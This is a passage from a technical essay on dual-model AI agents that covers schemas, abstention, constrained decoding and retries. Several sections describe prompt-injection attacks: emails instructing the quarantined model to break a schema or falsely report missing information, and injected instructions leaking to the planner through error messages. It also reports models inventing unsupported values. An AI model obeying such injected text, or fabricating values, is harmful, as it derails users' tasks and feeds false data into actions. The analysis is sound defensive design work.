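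Verma's task also differs from extraction because the published prompts contain the question and the results of earlier steps, but no separate place for a source text. A model that has to compose facts and invent identifiers has more chances to break a limit or pattern than one that copies an address from an email. The tests by Singh and colleagues and by Tenckhoff and colleagues are closer to extraction calls, and the main problem in those tests was wrong values.

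Also, none of these benchmarks included text written to cause failures. An attacker could write an email that tells the quarantined model to reply in prose or exceed a length limit. If the model obeyed, its reply would fail validation and the user's task might stop. These results don't measure how often this would work, so the failure rates apply at most to an agent that is not under attack.

Even harmless emails can fit a schema less well than the benchmark texts do. Tenckhoff and colleagues checked their messages by hand and removed or corrected those that did not match the reference answer, so that each message contained the information the model had to return. In an agent, the planner may require an address that the email does not contain, much as Microsoft's contract required entries for shifts in which nothing had happened.

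## “Insufficient information” answers and invented values

If a schema accepts only an address, the quarantined model has no valid way to indicate that an email does not contain Bob's address. Designers therefore add an "insufficient information" answer, which the model can return when the text lacks what the planner requested.

### What the planner can do with the reply

CaMeL turns an "insufficient information" reply into an error. According to Visual Summary's *CaMeL*, a second-hand account, the quarantined model sets the `have_enough_information` field to false, which triggers a `NotEnoughInformationError`. A program cannot overlook this error the way some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' programs overlooked their flag. The interpreter passes the error's type and location to the planner, which can then rewrite the program.

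However, the quarantined model cannot report what was missing. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026), another second-hand account, describes the reply as limited to whether the model has enough information. A note such as "the address is in the attachment" would help, but an attacker could control its wording, so it would expose the planner to untrusted text. Without knowing what was missing, the planner has to choose whether to try an older email, pass on a longer extract, ask the user for the address, or report that it failed.

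Visual Summary sorts 34 of CaMeL's failures on AgentDojo by cause. In five of them, the planner asked for data that the text did not contain. A more capable quarantined model would not have completed these tasks, because it would have had nothing to extract.

Search systems without this security constraint can pass on more detail. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to judge whether the passages found so far can answer a question and, if not, to list the gaps. Each gap is described by one of five categories, the person or thing concerned, the missing attribute and a short description, which the system uses to build its next search. In a dual-model agent, the planner could safely see the category, but the other three fields could carry an attacker's words.

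### Three outcomes

An insufficient-information answer is a correct abstention if the text lacks the answer, and a false abstention if the answer was there. If the text lacks the answer and the model returns a valid value anyway, that value is an invention. Three numbers determine how common each outcome is:

- a is the share of extraction calls whose text holds the answer.
- α is the false-abstention rate, the share of those calls in which the model abstains.
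- β is the invention rate, the share of the other calls in which the model returns a value.

Suppose a = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.4. These values are only an illustration.

| Outcome | Formula | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| False abstention | aα | 4.5% |
| Correct abstention | (1 − a)(1 − β) | 6% |
| Invention | (1 − a)β | 4% |
| Text holds the answer and the model returns a value | a(1 − α) | 85.5% |

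Reading the same text more accurately can recover only the 4.5%. For the 6%, the agent needs a different text or help from the user. A more careful model could correctly abstain in the 4%, which would prevent wrong actions but not find the missing address. The last group also contains errors, since a model can misread an answer that is in the text.

The program can detect only the overall abstention rate, which is 10.5% of calls. About 43% of those abstentions are false, so asking again about the same text would be pointless more than half the time. If the planner chose its texts better and a rose to 0.99, about 89% of abstentions would be false, even with the same quarantined model. The right response to an insufficient-information answer therefore depends partly on how good the planner's questions are.

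Benchmarks often blur these cases, but Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a field with a value, a field set to null and a field missing from the reply. When the reference answer has a value and the reply lacks the field, they count an omission, which loses true information. When the reference answer is null and the reply has a value, they count a hallucination, which can introduce false information into whatever software uses the reply next.

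### How a required field produces inventions

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measures how the invention rate changes with the answer format. The test inputs deliberately leave out the evidence. One set has 40 social-media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text. The model has to describe how people are reacting, so any specific claim about their views is invented.

Usman gave 13 models the same posts and the same question in three formats. In the first, the model writes a few sentences. In the second, it fills in a JSON schema that allows `insufficient_evidence` in fields with fixed options, and null in texts and lists. The third schema requires a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, and has no option for missing evidence. The table shows the percentage of replies with invented content:

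| Model | Prose | JSON with an exit | JSON without an exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (broke the schema in 39 of 53 replies) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (broke the schema in all 40 replies) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Seven other open models | 82 to 100 | 98 to 100 | 100 |

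The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a public mood in one of 40 prose replies, in none of its replies to the schema with an exit, and in all 40 replies to the schema without one. Usman concludes that the form itself causes invention, which is convincing for GPT-5.5 because only the format changed. The evidence is weaker for the other models. Eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose replies, so the schema could not raise their rates much. Sonnet 4.6 invented one about as often in every format.

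Haiku and Opus mostly avoided inventing values by refusing to fill in the form. Usman calls the drawback the "refusal tax", because software that expects JSON cannot use a refusal written in prose. In a dual-model agent, such a refusal would count as a schema violation.

A second set of inputs consists of 20 support tickets that list details such as priority and number of earlier contacts but include a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it replied in prose or had an exit. In structured replies without an exit, it invented a customer sentiment, such as "frustrated", for all 20 tickets and complaints for three. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field.

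In dual-model agents, Booleans and choices from a fixed list are safe to show the planner but leave the quarantined model no room for a disclaimer. Requiring a Boolean answer to "Is the sender annoyed?" forces the model to make a claim even if the email gives no clue.

The Claude models did not invent a customer's words or mood in any format. Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason. Software can handle this more easily than prose, but it would still fail the planner's schema. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were a response to missing evidence.

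Telling the model not to guess did not reliably prevent invented values. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention in prose answers from 39% to 4%. With the schema that had no explicit option for missing information, the instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, but it eliminated invention in Phi-4, which returned null values instead. This test had only ten trials per model.

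These rates may not apply to Bob's address. A ticket with high priority and three earlier contacts gives a model some reason to guess "frustrated", and a person forced to choose might do the same, but an email that doesn't mention Bob gives a model much less basis for guessing his address. Usman also tested only two subjects, both with synthetic inputs, and found that Sonnet's behaviour differed completely between them.

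### How well models abstain in other tests

Earlier research mostly let models answer in prose. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The share of these questions on which a model abstained (corresponding to 1 − β) ranged from almost all on one dataset to almost none on another. Larger models did little better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it.

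One category in this benchmark asks questions about a text that leaves out a key detail, much like an extraction call for a value the text doesn't contain. Across checkpoints from one model's training, fine-tuning on example answers made it abstain more in most categories but less in this one. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few incomplete texts.

Reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models have some internal indication of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. In an extraction call, the schema usually passes on only the final value, so any doubt expressed before it would be lost.

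The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Newer models invent answers less often in at least one test, though some abstain far too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images, including 12 questions whose right answer was "insufficient evidence". With three runs per question, ten models gave that answer in at least 30 of 36 runs, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it in only five.

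GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36 of these runs, but also in 38.8% of runs on image-recognition questions that had an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained correctly in 35 of the 36 runs and wrongly in 4.2% of the recognition runs. Both models therefore had a β near zero, but Astra's α was about nine times as high as Opus's. Astra declined 25 recognition questions in all three runs, and Opus answered 12 of those correctly every time.

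Much of Astra's false abstention came from stopping early, since in 95% of those runs it never opened an image. A quarantined model has the text in its prompt and does not need to open anything, so Astra's α would probably be lower on a short email. Even in the same test, it abstained in only 0.7% of runs on questions it could answer by calculation.

A high abstention rate also does not show that a model notices missing answers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both included an option to abstain. With the right answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by an average of only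 5.05 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Those models had no source text, so they may have abstained because they did not know the answer, which would be reasonable even when the right option was present. The comparison is still useful for testing quarantined models. A researcher could ask the same question about an email with Bob's address and a copy without it, and measure α and β together.

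### Nullable fields, flags and "unclear"

A planner can provide an exit in three main ways. Written as Pydantic schemas, they look like this:

```
class Nullable(BaseModel):
    address: EmailStr | None        # null means "not in the text"

class WithFlag(BaseModel):
    found: bool
    address: EmailStr | None

class WithOption(BaseModel):
    wants_meeting: Literal["yes", "no", "unclear"]
```

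A nullable field is the simplest way to let a model report insufficient information. In the first schema, the model may return null but may not omit the field, which preserves the distinction that Ferguson and colleagues draw between null and missing. *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting data from images, instructs models to fill required text fields with "#" when they cannot find the value, unless the schema allows null. If the field has fixed options and no default, they must return the first option. Software can recognise "#" as a placeholder, but it cannot tell whether the model extracted the first option from the image or used it as filler.

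Usman's second format combined nullable fields with an `insufficient_evidence` option. It worked for GPT-5.5 and in 91% of Opus 4.8's replies. Sonnet 4.6 used the option in 10% of replies, and eight of the nine open models used it in 8% or fewer. Five open models invented a value in every reply, even when Usman restricted their output to tokens that fit the schema, which included the option. These models sometimes answered `insufficient_evidence` for how controversial the post was, but never for its sentiment.

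The quarantined model is an obvious place to save money. Willison points out that CaMeL can use a smaller model there, perhaps one on the user's own machine. Usman's results suggest first testing how reliably such a model reports insufficient information.

A separate flag worked much better with small models in another experiment. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) required a JSON reply with a decision field ("answer" or "abstain"), an answer, a confidence score and a reason. The questions came from two standard datasets, and in one condition none of the five passages contained the answer. When told to abstain if the passages were insufficient, three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 3% of the time in that condition.

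Two of those models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, invented a reaction in every reply to Usman's schema with an exit. The separate decision may explain part of this difference, since the model has to decide explicitly whether to answer. But Setiawan also gave the models an explicit rule about abstaining, and asked for facts such as a singer's name rather than the mood of a crowd. Neither experiment changed only the type of exit, so they do not show that a flag is better than a nullable field.

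A flag can also contradict the value beside it. If `found` is false but `address` contains an address, the program has to decide which to trust. The flag also indicates only whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, not whether the text is true. When Setiawan replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one, the same models with the same instruction answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name.

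The "unclear" option suits questions with a short list of answers. It weakens security only slightly, because adding it to a two-option question raises the maximum information an answer can carry from 1 bit to about 1.6 bits. Usman recommends adding such an option to every required field with fixed choices.

### When an easy exit does harm

Offering a model an "insufficient information" option can also lead it to abstain on questions it could have answered. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false logic questions that all had a definite answer. Three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder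 for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But guessing would give 50%, so if the models knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about a third. By that estimate, most of these abstentions reflected real uncertainty, though a third were unnecessary, which is still a high rate.

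The effect grew with the number of reasoning steps and shrank in larger models. It almost disappeared on questions with four options. Finding an address in an email takes far fewer steps than the hardest of these puzzles, so the loss is probably smaller in most extraction calls. Yes-or-no questions about an email are closest to the format that produced the loss.

Instructions to abstain can also make a model decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 50 questions. An instruction to abstain cut invented answers from 30% to zero, but the model also declined one of the ten answerable questions. An external check on whether the answer was stable and supported by the text avoided that error, but let through an answer in seven of the ten cases where two sources contradicted each other.

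Checks of this kind can also add false abstentions. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), a verification step replaced many correctly extracted values with null, mainly when the evidence was spread over several parts of the document. A null in the final data may therefore come from the verification step rather than the model.

Restricting a model to extracts from the source does not always make it abstain more. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system in which the model can only give faithful extracts or reply "No answer". With Llama 3.1 and several passages per question, its accuracy at recognising unanswerable questions was 0.832 both with and without the restriction.

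Whether an exit is worthwhile depends on a as well as on the model. Suppose that, in the earlier example, an exit lowers β from 0.4 to 0.1 but raises α from 0.05 to 0.10. Inventions fall from 4% to 1% of calls, while false abstentions rise from 4.5% to 9%. Because nine texts in ten hold the answer, a one-point change in α affects nine times as many calls as a one-point change in β.

An agent whose quarantined model can answer "insufficient information" could score lower on a benchmark that counts completed tasks, since most of the invented values it avoids would have failed the task anyway. It could still be the better agent, because a user can usually recover from a reply that the address was not found, but not from a confidential document sent to an invented address. For a low-risk step such as sorting newsletters, though, the extra abstentions may be worse than the wrong guesses.

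### False abstentions caused by an attacker

An attacker could also trigger a false insufficient-information answer by adding a line to an email that tells any model reading it to report that the information is missing. If the quarantined model obeys, α rises to 1 for that email, and the user's task stops when the program receives the answer.

An email that caused a false abstention would deny service without hijacking the agent, because the injection still changes only a value, as *CaMeLoT* explains for CaMeL. The attacker may cause the planner to write a new program but cannot choose its contents. The claim that an email could cause a false abstention is inferred from the design, not measured.

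The program cannot distinguish this reply from an ordinary abstention, so its fallback has to be safe in both cases. Asking the user is safe, but letting a FIDES planner open the email to look for the address is not.

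## What constrained decoding fixes and what it leaves

Constrained decoding prevents most schema violations because the model can only generate tokens that keep its reply valid. But it gives the model no extra information about the text. If an email contains no date and the schema requires one, the model has to produce one.

### How masking works

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities before the pick. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that comes down to four steps:

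1. Before generation starts, an engine compiles the schema into an automaton or grammar, a set of states and rules for what can come next in a valid reply.
2. At each step, the engine finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid reply.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks a token and the engine updates its state. The loop ends when the model picks the end token, which the engine permits only after a complete reply.

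The `Meeting` schema from earlier requires the minutes to be an integer. Once the model has written the field's name, the engine allows digits but no quotation mark, so the model cannot answer "about three quarters of an hour".

Outlines compiles a schema into a finite-state machine, while XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton, whose stack lets it track brackets nested to any depth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the time to compile a complex schema with a finite-state machine at one to five seconds. Most software compiles a schema once and reuses it for many requests, but the planner in a dual-model agent may write a new schema for every extraction call, so the agent could face this delay each time. Faster engines largely remove the problem, since *XGrammar-2* (2026) reports compiling most of a large set of real schemas within a millisecond each.

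### What masking does to the probabilities

Let p(t) be the model's original probability for token t, and let Z be the total probability of all allowed tokens. After masking, each allowed token has the probability

p′(t) = p(t) / Z

and every other token has probability zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, then depends only on Z:

D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(t) ln [p′(t) / p(t)] = Σ p′(t) ln (1/Z) = −ln Z

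If the model was certain to pick an allowed token anyway, Z is 1 and the constraint changes nothing. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call Z the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. They show that the divergence for a whole reply is the expected sum of −ln Z over its steps, so small distortions at many steps can add up.

Suppose an email proposes a meeting without giving a date, and the schema requires one in the form 2026-12-11. The model has written the field name and an opening quotation mark. These probabilities are made up for illustration:

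| Next token | Original probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" (the start of "not stated") | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| "2026" | 0.08 | yes | 0.80 |
| "2027" | 0.02 | yes | 0.20 |

Here Z is 0.1 and the divergence is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. The model then fills in a month and a day, producing a valid date even though it had put 90% of its probability on the answer that there was none. Software that records only the masked probabilities would log 80% confidence in a year to which the model gave 8% before masking. Recording Z as well would be an easy way to spot such values, if the agent's developer has access to the model's token probabilities.

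Making the field nullable helps less than one might expect, because the model must choose between null and an opening quotation mark before it writes the value. Suppose it gives null a probability of 0.1 and the quotation mark 0.9, mostly because "not stated" is its most likely reply. Both tokens are allowed, so the engine masks neither, but after the quotation mark it allows only a date. Without masking, the probabilities of the full replies are 0.81 for "not stated", 0.10 for null and 0.09 for a date. Null is slightly more likely than a date, yet masking produces a date 90% of the time.

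The error arises because the engine checks only whether some valid reply remains possible, not how likely the model is to produce it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, describe methods that try to sample from the model's own distribution over complete valid replies. In the example, doing so would return null 53% of the time. Exact sampling is intractable, so the methods approximate it, which takes extra computation. Telling the quarantined model about null in the prompt is simpler and should make it more likely to choose null in time, though some of the open models in Usman's experiments did not use an exit that the prompt described and the constraint allowed.

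### What the constraint guarantees

If the engine supports the whole schema and generation runs to the end, the reply will parse, contain every required field, have the right types and use only listed options. Constrained decoding would therefore have prevented all three violations in the `Meeting` reply shown earlier, but the replacement values might be no better, and validation would not flag them. Instead of "Friday", the model would have to give a calendar date, which it may get wrong if it doesn't know when Julia sent the email. It would have to supply a number of minutes even if she never mentioned one. The 60-character sentence with directions would have to end by the fortieth character, perhaps in the middle of a word.

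*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tests five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, 78.6% to 100% of replies fit the schema, depending on the model. When either Outlines or XGrammar constrained the output, all replies did. The clearest gain was on a receipt task, where two models had returned prices as text, such as "$4.98", and scored zero. With the constraint, they returned numbers, and every value was correct.

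Another task called for two actions, a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema set a minimum of one action. A different model produced both actions under XGrammar and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The test is small, with each task worth about seven percentage points of a model's validity rate, so the examples are more informative than the averages.

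Pydantic can check one field against another, for example that a meeting ends after it starts. As Verma points out, JSON Schema has no equivalent for such cross-field checks, and an engine cannot enforce them during decoding. A reply can also reach the output length limit before the object's closing bracket, and a hosted model may return a refusal instead of the object. An agent therefore still needs a validator after constrained decoding.

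### Schemas that engines do not fully support

JSON Schema has many features, and engines implement different subsets of them. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the reply then passed a separate validator. The open-source engines all ran with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini used their own models, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others:

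| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% |

Outlines did worse than no engine on the GitHub schemas, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI scored low because its service accepted only 30% of the smaller GitHub schemas, though 97% of the replies to those it accepted were valid. Guidance scored highest, but several of the researchers work at Microsoft, where it originated.

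These figures date from January 2025, and developers have updated the engines since. The newer XGrammar-2 results on the same schemas are for speed, not coverage. Planners mostly write small schemas that resemble the function calls in the first column, so that column's 86% to 96% coverage is probably the best estimate for a dual-model agent. Current engines should do better.

How an engine handles an unsupported rule matters as much as how often it encounters one. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. Outlines failed to compile at least one schema in 42 categories, and XGrammar in only three. But XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 categories, compared with one for Guidance. An engine that accepts a schema but skips a rule gives no warning. A compilation error occurs before any model has read the email, so the planner can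 safely receive the error and write a simpler schema.

Skipped rules could also weaken security. FIDES lets a value's type influence what the agent may do with it, on the assumption that the value matches its declared type, such as Boolean. An agent that relies on types in this way should check each value after decoding, even if the engine is supposed to enforce them.

### Does the constraint make answers worse?

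In 2024, Zhi Rui Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a fixed format. Will Kurt replied for .txt, the company that develops Outlines, and blamed the result on poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues then repeated three of the reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts and Llama 3.1 8B. The four open-source constrained decoding engines matched or improved on the accuracy of unconstrained decoding. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine.

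Later experiments measured the accuracy lost by asking for a format separately from the accuracy lost by enforcing it, and their results differ on which loss is larger. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.6. Reddy and colleagues found the reverse with six models on competition mathematics. Asking lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 9 to 28. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes most of the loss to enforcement, but the size of the loss varied widely between models. On 200 GSM8K problems, enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had gained accuracy in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

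Part of the explanation is probably whether the schema lets the model reason before it answers. Geng and colleagues used a schema with a reasoning field before the answer, while the example schema that Reddy and colleagues print has only a field for the final answer. When that schema is enforced, the model has to answer immediately, whereas without enforcement it can work through the problem before giving the JSON. The apparent drop in performance from masking may therefore be largely due to the model answering without reasoning first.

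Most extraction calls need little reasoning, so these losses probably overstate what a quarantined model would lose. Newer commercial models also seem to handle enforced JSON well. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did slightly better with it than in free text on all three kinds of problem. GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.0 points on science and gained on the other two, but enforcing other formats, such as XML, lowered its scores sharply.

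### When small models fill in the wrong value

The cost could be higher for an agent that uses a small local model to read untrusted text. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. The outcomes divide up as follows:

| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
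| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | about 0% |

Constrained decoding barely changed the share of replies that were both usable and right. It turned almost all the invalid replies into valid wrong ones, so a program would lose its only warning that something had gone wrong. Some of the invalid replies had contained the right answer, and if those are counted as correct, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. However, SmolLM2, the one model outside the Qwen family, became more accurate under the constraint.

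Ray's second experiment is closer to an extraction call. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid in both modes, but 91.5% were correct when the prompt just asked for JSON, compared with 48.0% when the engine enforced it. In one case, the model entered 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A calendar would accept that, and so would the `Meeting` schema, which has a limit of 480.

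All 104 wrong entries under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. The schema permitted any positive integer, so the engine did not prevent the model from giving the right number. Ray does not establish why this field was wrong so often. Because the experiment used a single model and nearly all the errors were in one field, a quirk of that model or its software could account for much of the drop. The result is a good reason to test an engine with the intended quarantined model, though it is weak evidence that other systems would see a 43-point loss.

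### Constraint and abstention

An option such as "unclear" is useful only if the model chooses it when it should. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested whether small models still do so when constrained decoding limits them to a fixed list of answers. Each model saw a request and ten tools, and had to name the right tool or answer "None". Each of the 200 requests had two versions, one with a suitable tool and one without. In the constrained condition, the model could output only one of the ten tool names or "None".

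The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with letting the model write freely:

| Model | No suitable tool, English | No suitable tool, Korean | Suitable tool, English | Suitable tool, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −29.5 | −0.5 | +17.0 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −26.5 | −24.5 | +11.2 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | −8.8 | +1.5 | +59.6 | +62.7 |

Constrained decoding made the models better at naming a tool but mostly worse at declining. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see an average gain of 7.7 points and could miss the losses in the first two columns.

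A constraint also determines where a reply ends, so Lee added a condition in which the models wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the score on requests with no suitable tool by 20.0 points, and adding the list of options raised it by 19.5. The table shows a net effect near zero because these two effects nearly cancel out. Across the experiment, adding the list to one-line replies corrected 698 cases in which a model had failed to decline a request. In 545 of these, the reply without the list had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the constraint repairs unreadable output without improving the model's judgement.

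A quarantined model does not choose tools, but answering a question with the options "yes", "no" and "unclear" is a choice of the same form, so a small quarantined model may well choose "unclear" less often under constrained decoding. This is an inference from three models of one family.

Lee's exploratory analysis also supports recording Z. The harm from the constraint did not depend on the share of probability the engine removed until that share reached about 0.48, after which the harm rose steeply. In the missing-date example, the share was 0.9.

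### Writing a draft first

Letting the model answer freely before the engine applies the schema reduces the distortion. In draft-conditioned decoding, which Reddy and colleagues propose, a model first writes an unrestricted draft. A second pass then produces the structured reply under the constraint, with the draft in the prompt. A model that has read the answer in its draft is more likely to begin the JSON without being forced to, so Z is higher and masking changes less.

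Across six models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the share of replies that were both valid and correct rose from 32.9% under ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5%. On GSM8K, the smallest model improved from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest from 86.4% to 95.2%. Ray found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison of four small models, which got 26.8% right when the schema allowed only an answer, 36.5% when it included a field for a rationale, and 40.7% when they answered freely before the constraint was applied.

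A dual-model agent could use this method without exposing the planner to untrusted text, as long as the draft stays on the quarantined side and only the typed value reaches the planner. The draft would need the same low-trust label as the email, because an injection in the email could influence it. Each extraction call would require a second generation, though a smaller model can handle it.

Drafting does not help when the schema lacks a suitable option. Even if the model notes in its draft that the email gives no date, a schema that requires one still forces the model to supply it. An optional part of the method could even make inventions more likely. It generates several drafts and keeps the one whose structured reply has the highest total of ln Z. If the schema has no option for a missing date, a draft with an invented date would tend to score higher than one that correctly reported none.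 Adding that option avoids this bias, since the second pass can copy the correct draft into a valid reply.

### Why FIDES ran without it

FIDES is the only dual-model agent whose published evaluation bears directly on whether constrained decoding is needed. Its design uses constrained decoding to enforce the type that the planner specifies, but Costa and colleagues left it out of their AgentDojo experiments because they found it "unnecessary for the majority of tasks". Instead, the planner stated the expected type in each query, and the quarantined model was instructed to return that type.

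This is some evidence that GPT-4o and o1 usually returned replies in a usable form when asked. It fits with Costa and colleagues' manual review of the failed GPT-4o tasks, in which they attributed the failures to security policies and the planner's mistakes and did not list malformed replies as a cause. It also fits with general tests of structured output, where simple types caused few violations.

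However, the tasks were not very demanding in this respect. Costa and colleagues classify 26 of the 97 tasks as needing no model to read hidden text. In the rest, the planner asked for one item at a time, often as a plain string, which any text satisfies. The result might have been different if the planner had asked for several fields with length limits and patterns, as Verma did.

Costa and colleagues also do not report how many replies broke the expected type, or how many tasks were in the minority that the constraint might have helped. They did not run the same tasks with the constraint on, so their results cannot show how much utility it would have added. This comparison would be easy to run on AgentDojo. It would be more useful if it also counted invented values, because a constraint could reduce failed calls while increasing wrong ones.

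We can infer even less about security from the omission. The policies in the evaluation checked where data came from and who could read it, but not its type, so the experiments never depended on whether a value declared as a Boolean really was one. A deployed agent that lets the planner act on low-capacity values does depend on this, because an injection could make the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question with a paragraph of instructions. Constrained decoding would stop the model from generating that paragraph, while a strict validator would reject it afterwards and the call would fail.

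## Retries when the planner may not see the error

When a reply fails validation, the obvious fix is to ask again and include the error message. A dual-model agent can do this safely if the message goes back to the quarantined model. A message sent to the planner may contain words from the email. Even if it doesn't, the planner learns of a failure that the email's author could have caused deliberately.

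### Three places to retry

An agent can repeat the same extraction call, let the planner change the call, or run the whole program again:

| What the agent repeats | Who receives the error | How untrusted text could influence the planner |
|---|---|---|
| the same extraction call | the quarantined model | it can't, if the software hides the attempts and returns only a valid value or a fixed failure code |
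| the call, with a new question or schema | the planner | through any part of the message that the quarantined model wrote |
| the whole program, usually rewritten | the planner | through the message, and through which runs fail |

Repeating the same call is the safest choice because the quarantined model has already read the email, so the error can't expose it to anything worse. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) includes code for such a loop in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a security label. The function opens an empty conversation with the quarantined model and asks for a value. If it can't parse the reply, it sends back the parse error, up to three times. It discards the conversation afterwards.

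The published function also shows how easily a detected failure can go unreported. Internally, it produces a success flag and a value, but it returns only the value. If all four attempts fail, the program receives the text of the last parse error where it expected an answer.

A planner that changes the call needs information about what went wrong, but error messages often contain more than that. In Verma's pipeline, the message for a badly formed identifier quotes the identifier, and Pydantic's printed errors quote the rejected input by default. This is harmless when the message returns to the model that wrote the input. But if an injection makes the quarantined model return "forward the last ten emails to this address" as Bob's email address, `EmailStr` rejects the sentence and the planner receives it in the error message.

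The software can avoid this by sending only an error type from a fixed list and the name of the field, which the planner wrote itself. CaMeL passes on the error's type and location, according to the second-hand account mentioned earlier. Even the location can be unsafe if the schema accepts arbitrary field names, because it may then include a name that the quarantined model made up.

A FIDES planner can replace one query and keep the results of its earlier steps, but a CaMeL planner has to write and run a new program.

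### How much repetition can recover

Suppose 10% of extraction calls fail on the first attempt. If each retry fails independently with the same probability, the chance that four attempts in a row fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so three retries would practically eliminate schema violations.

Now suppose that 4% of calls always fail, for example because the planner set a length limit below the length of the right answer. The other 96% fail 6.25% of the time. The first attempt still fails in 10% of calls, because 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10. In general, if a share h always fails and the rest fail with probability q, the share still failing after n attempts is

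h + (1 − h)qⁿ

| Attempts | Still failing if all failures are independent | Still failing if 4% of calls always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.02% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 4.00% |

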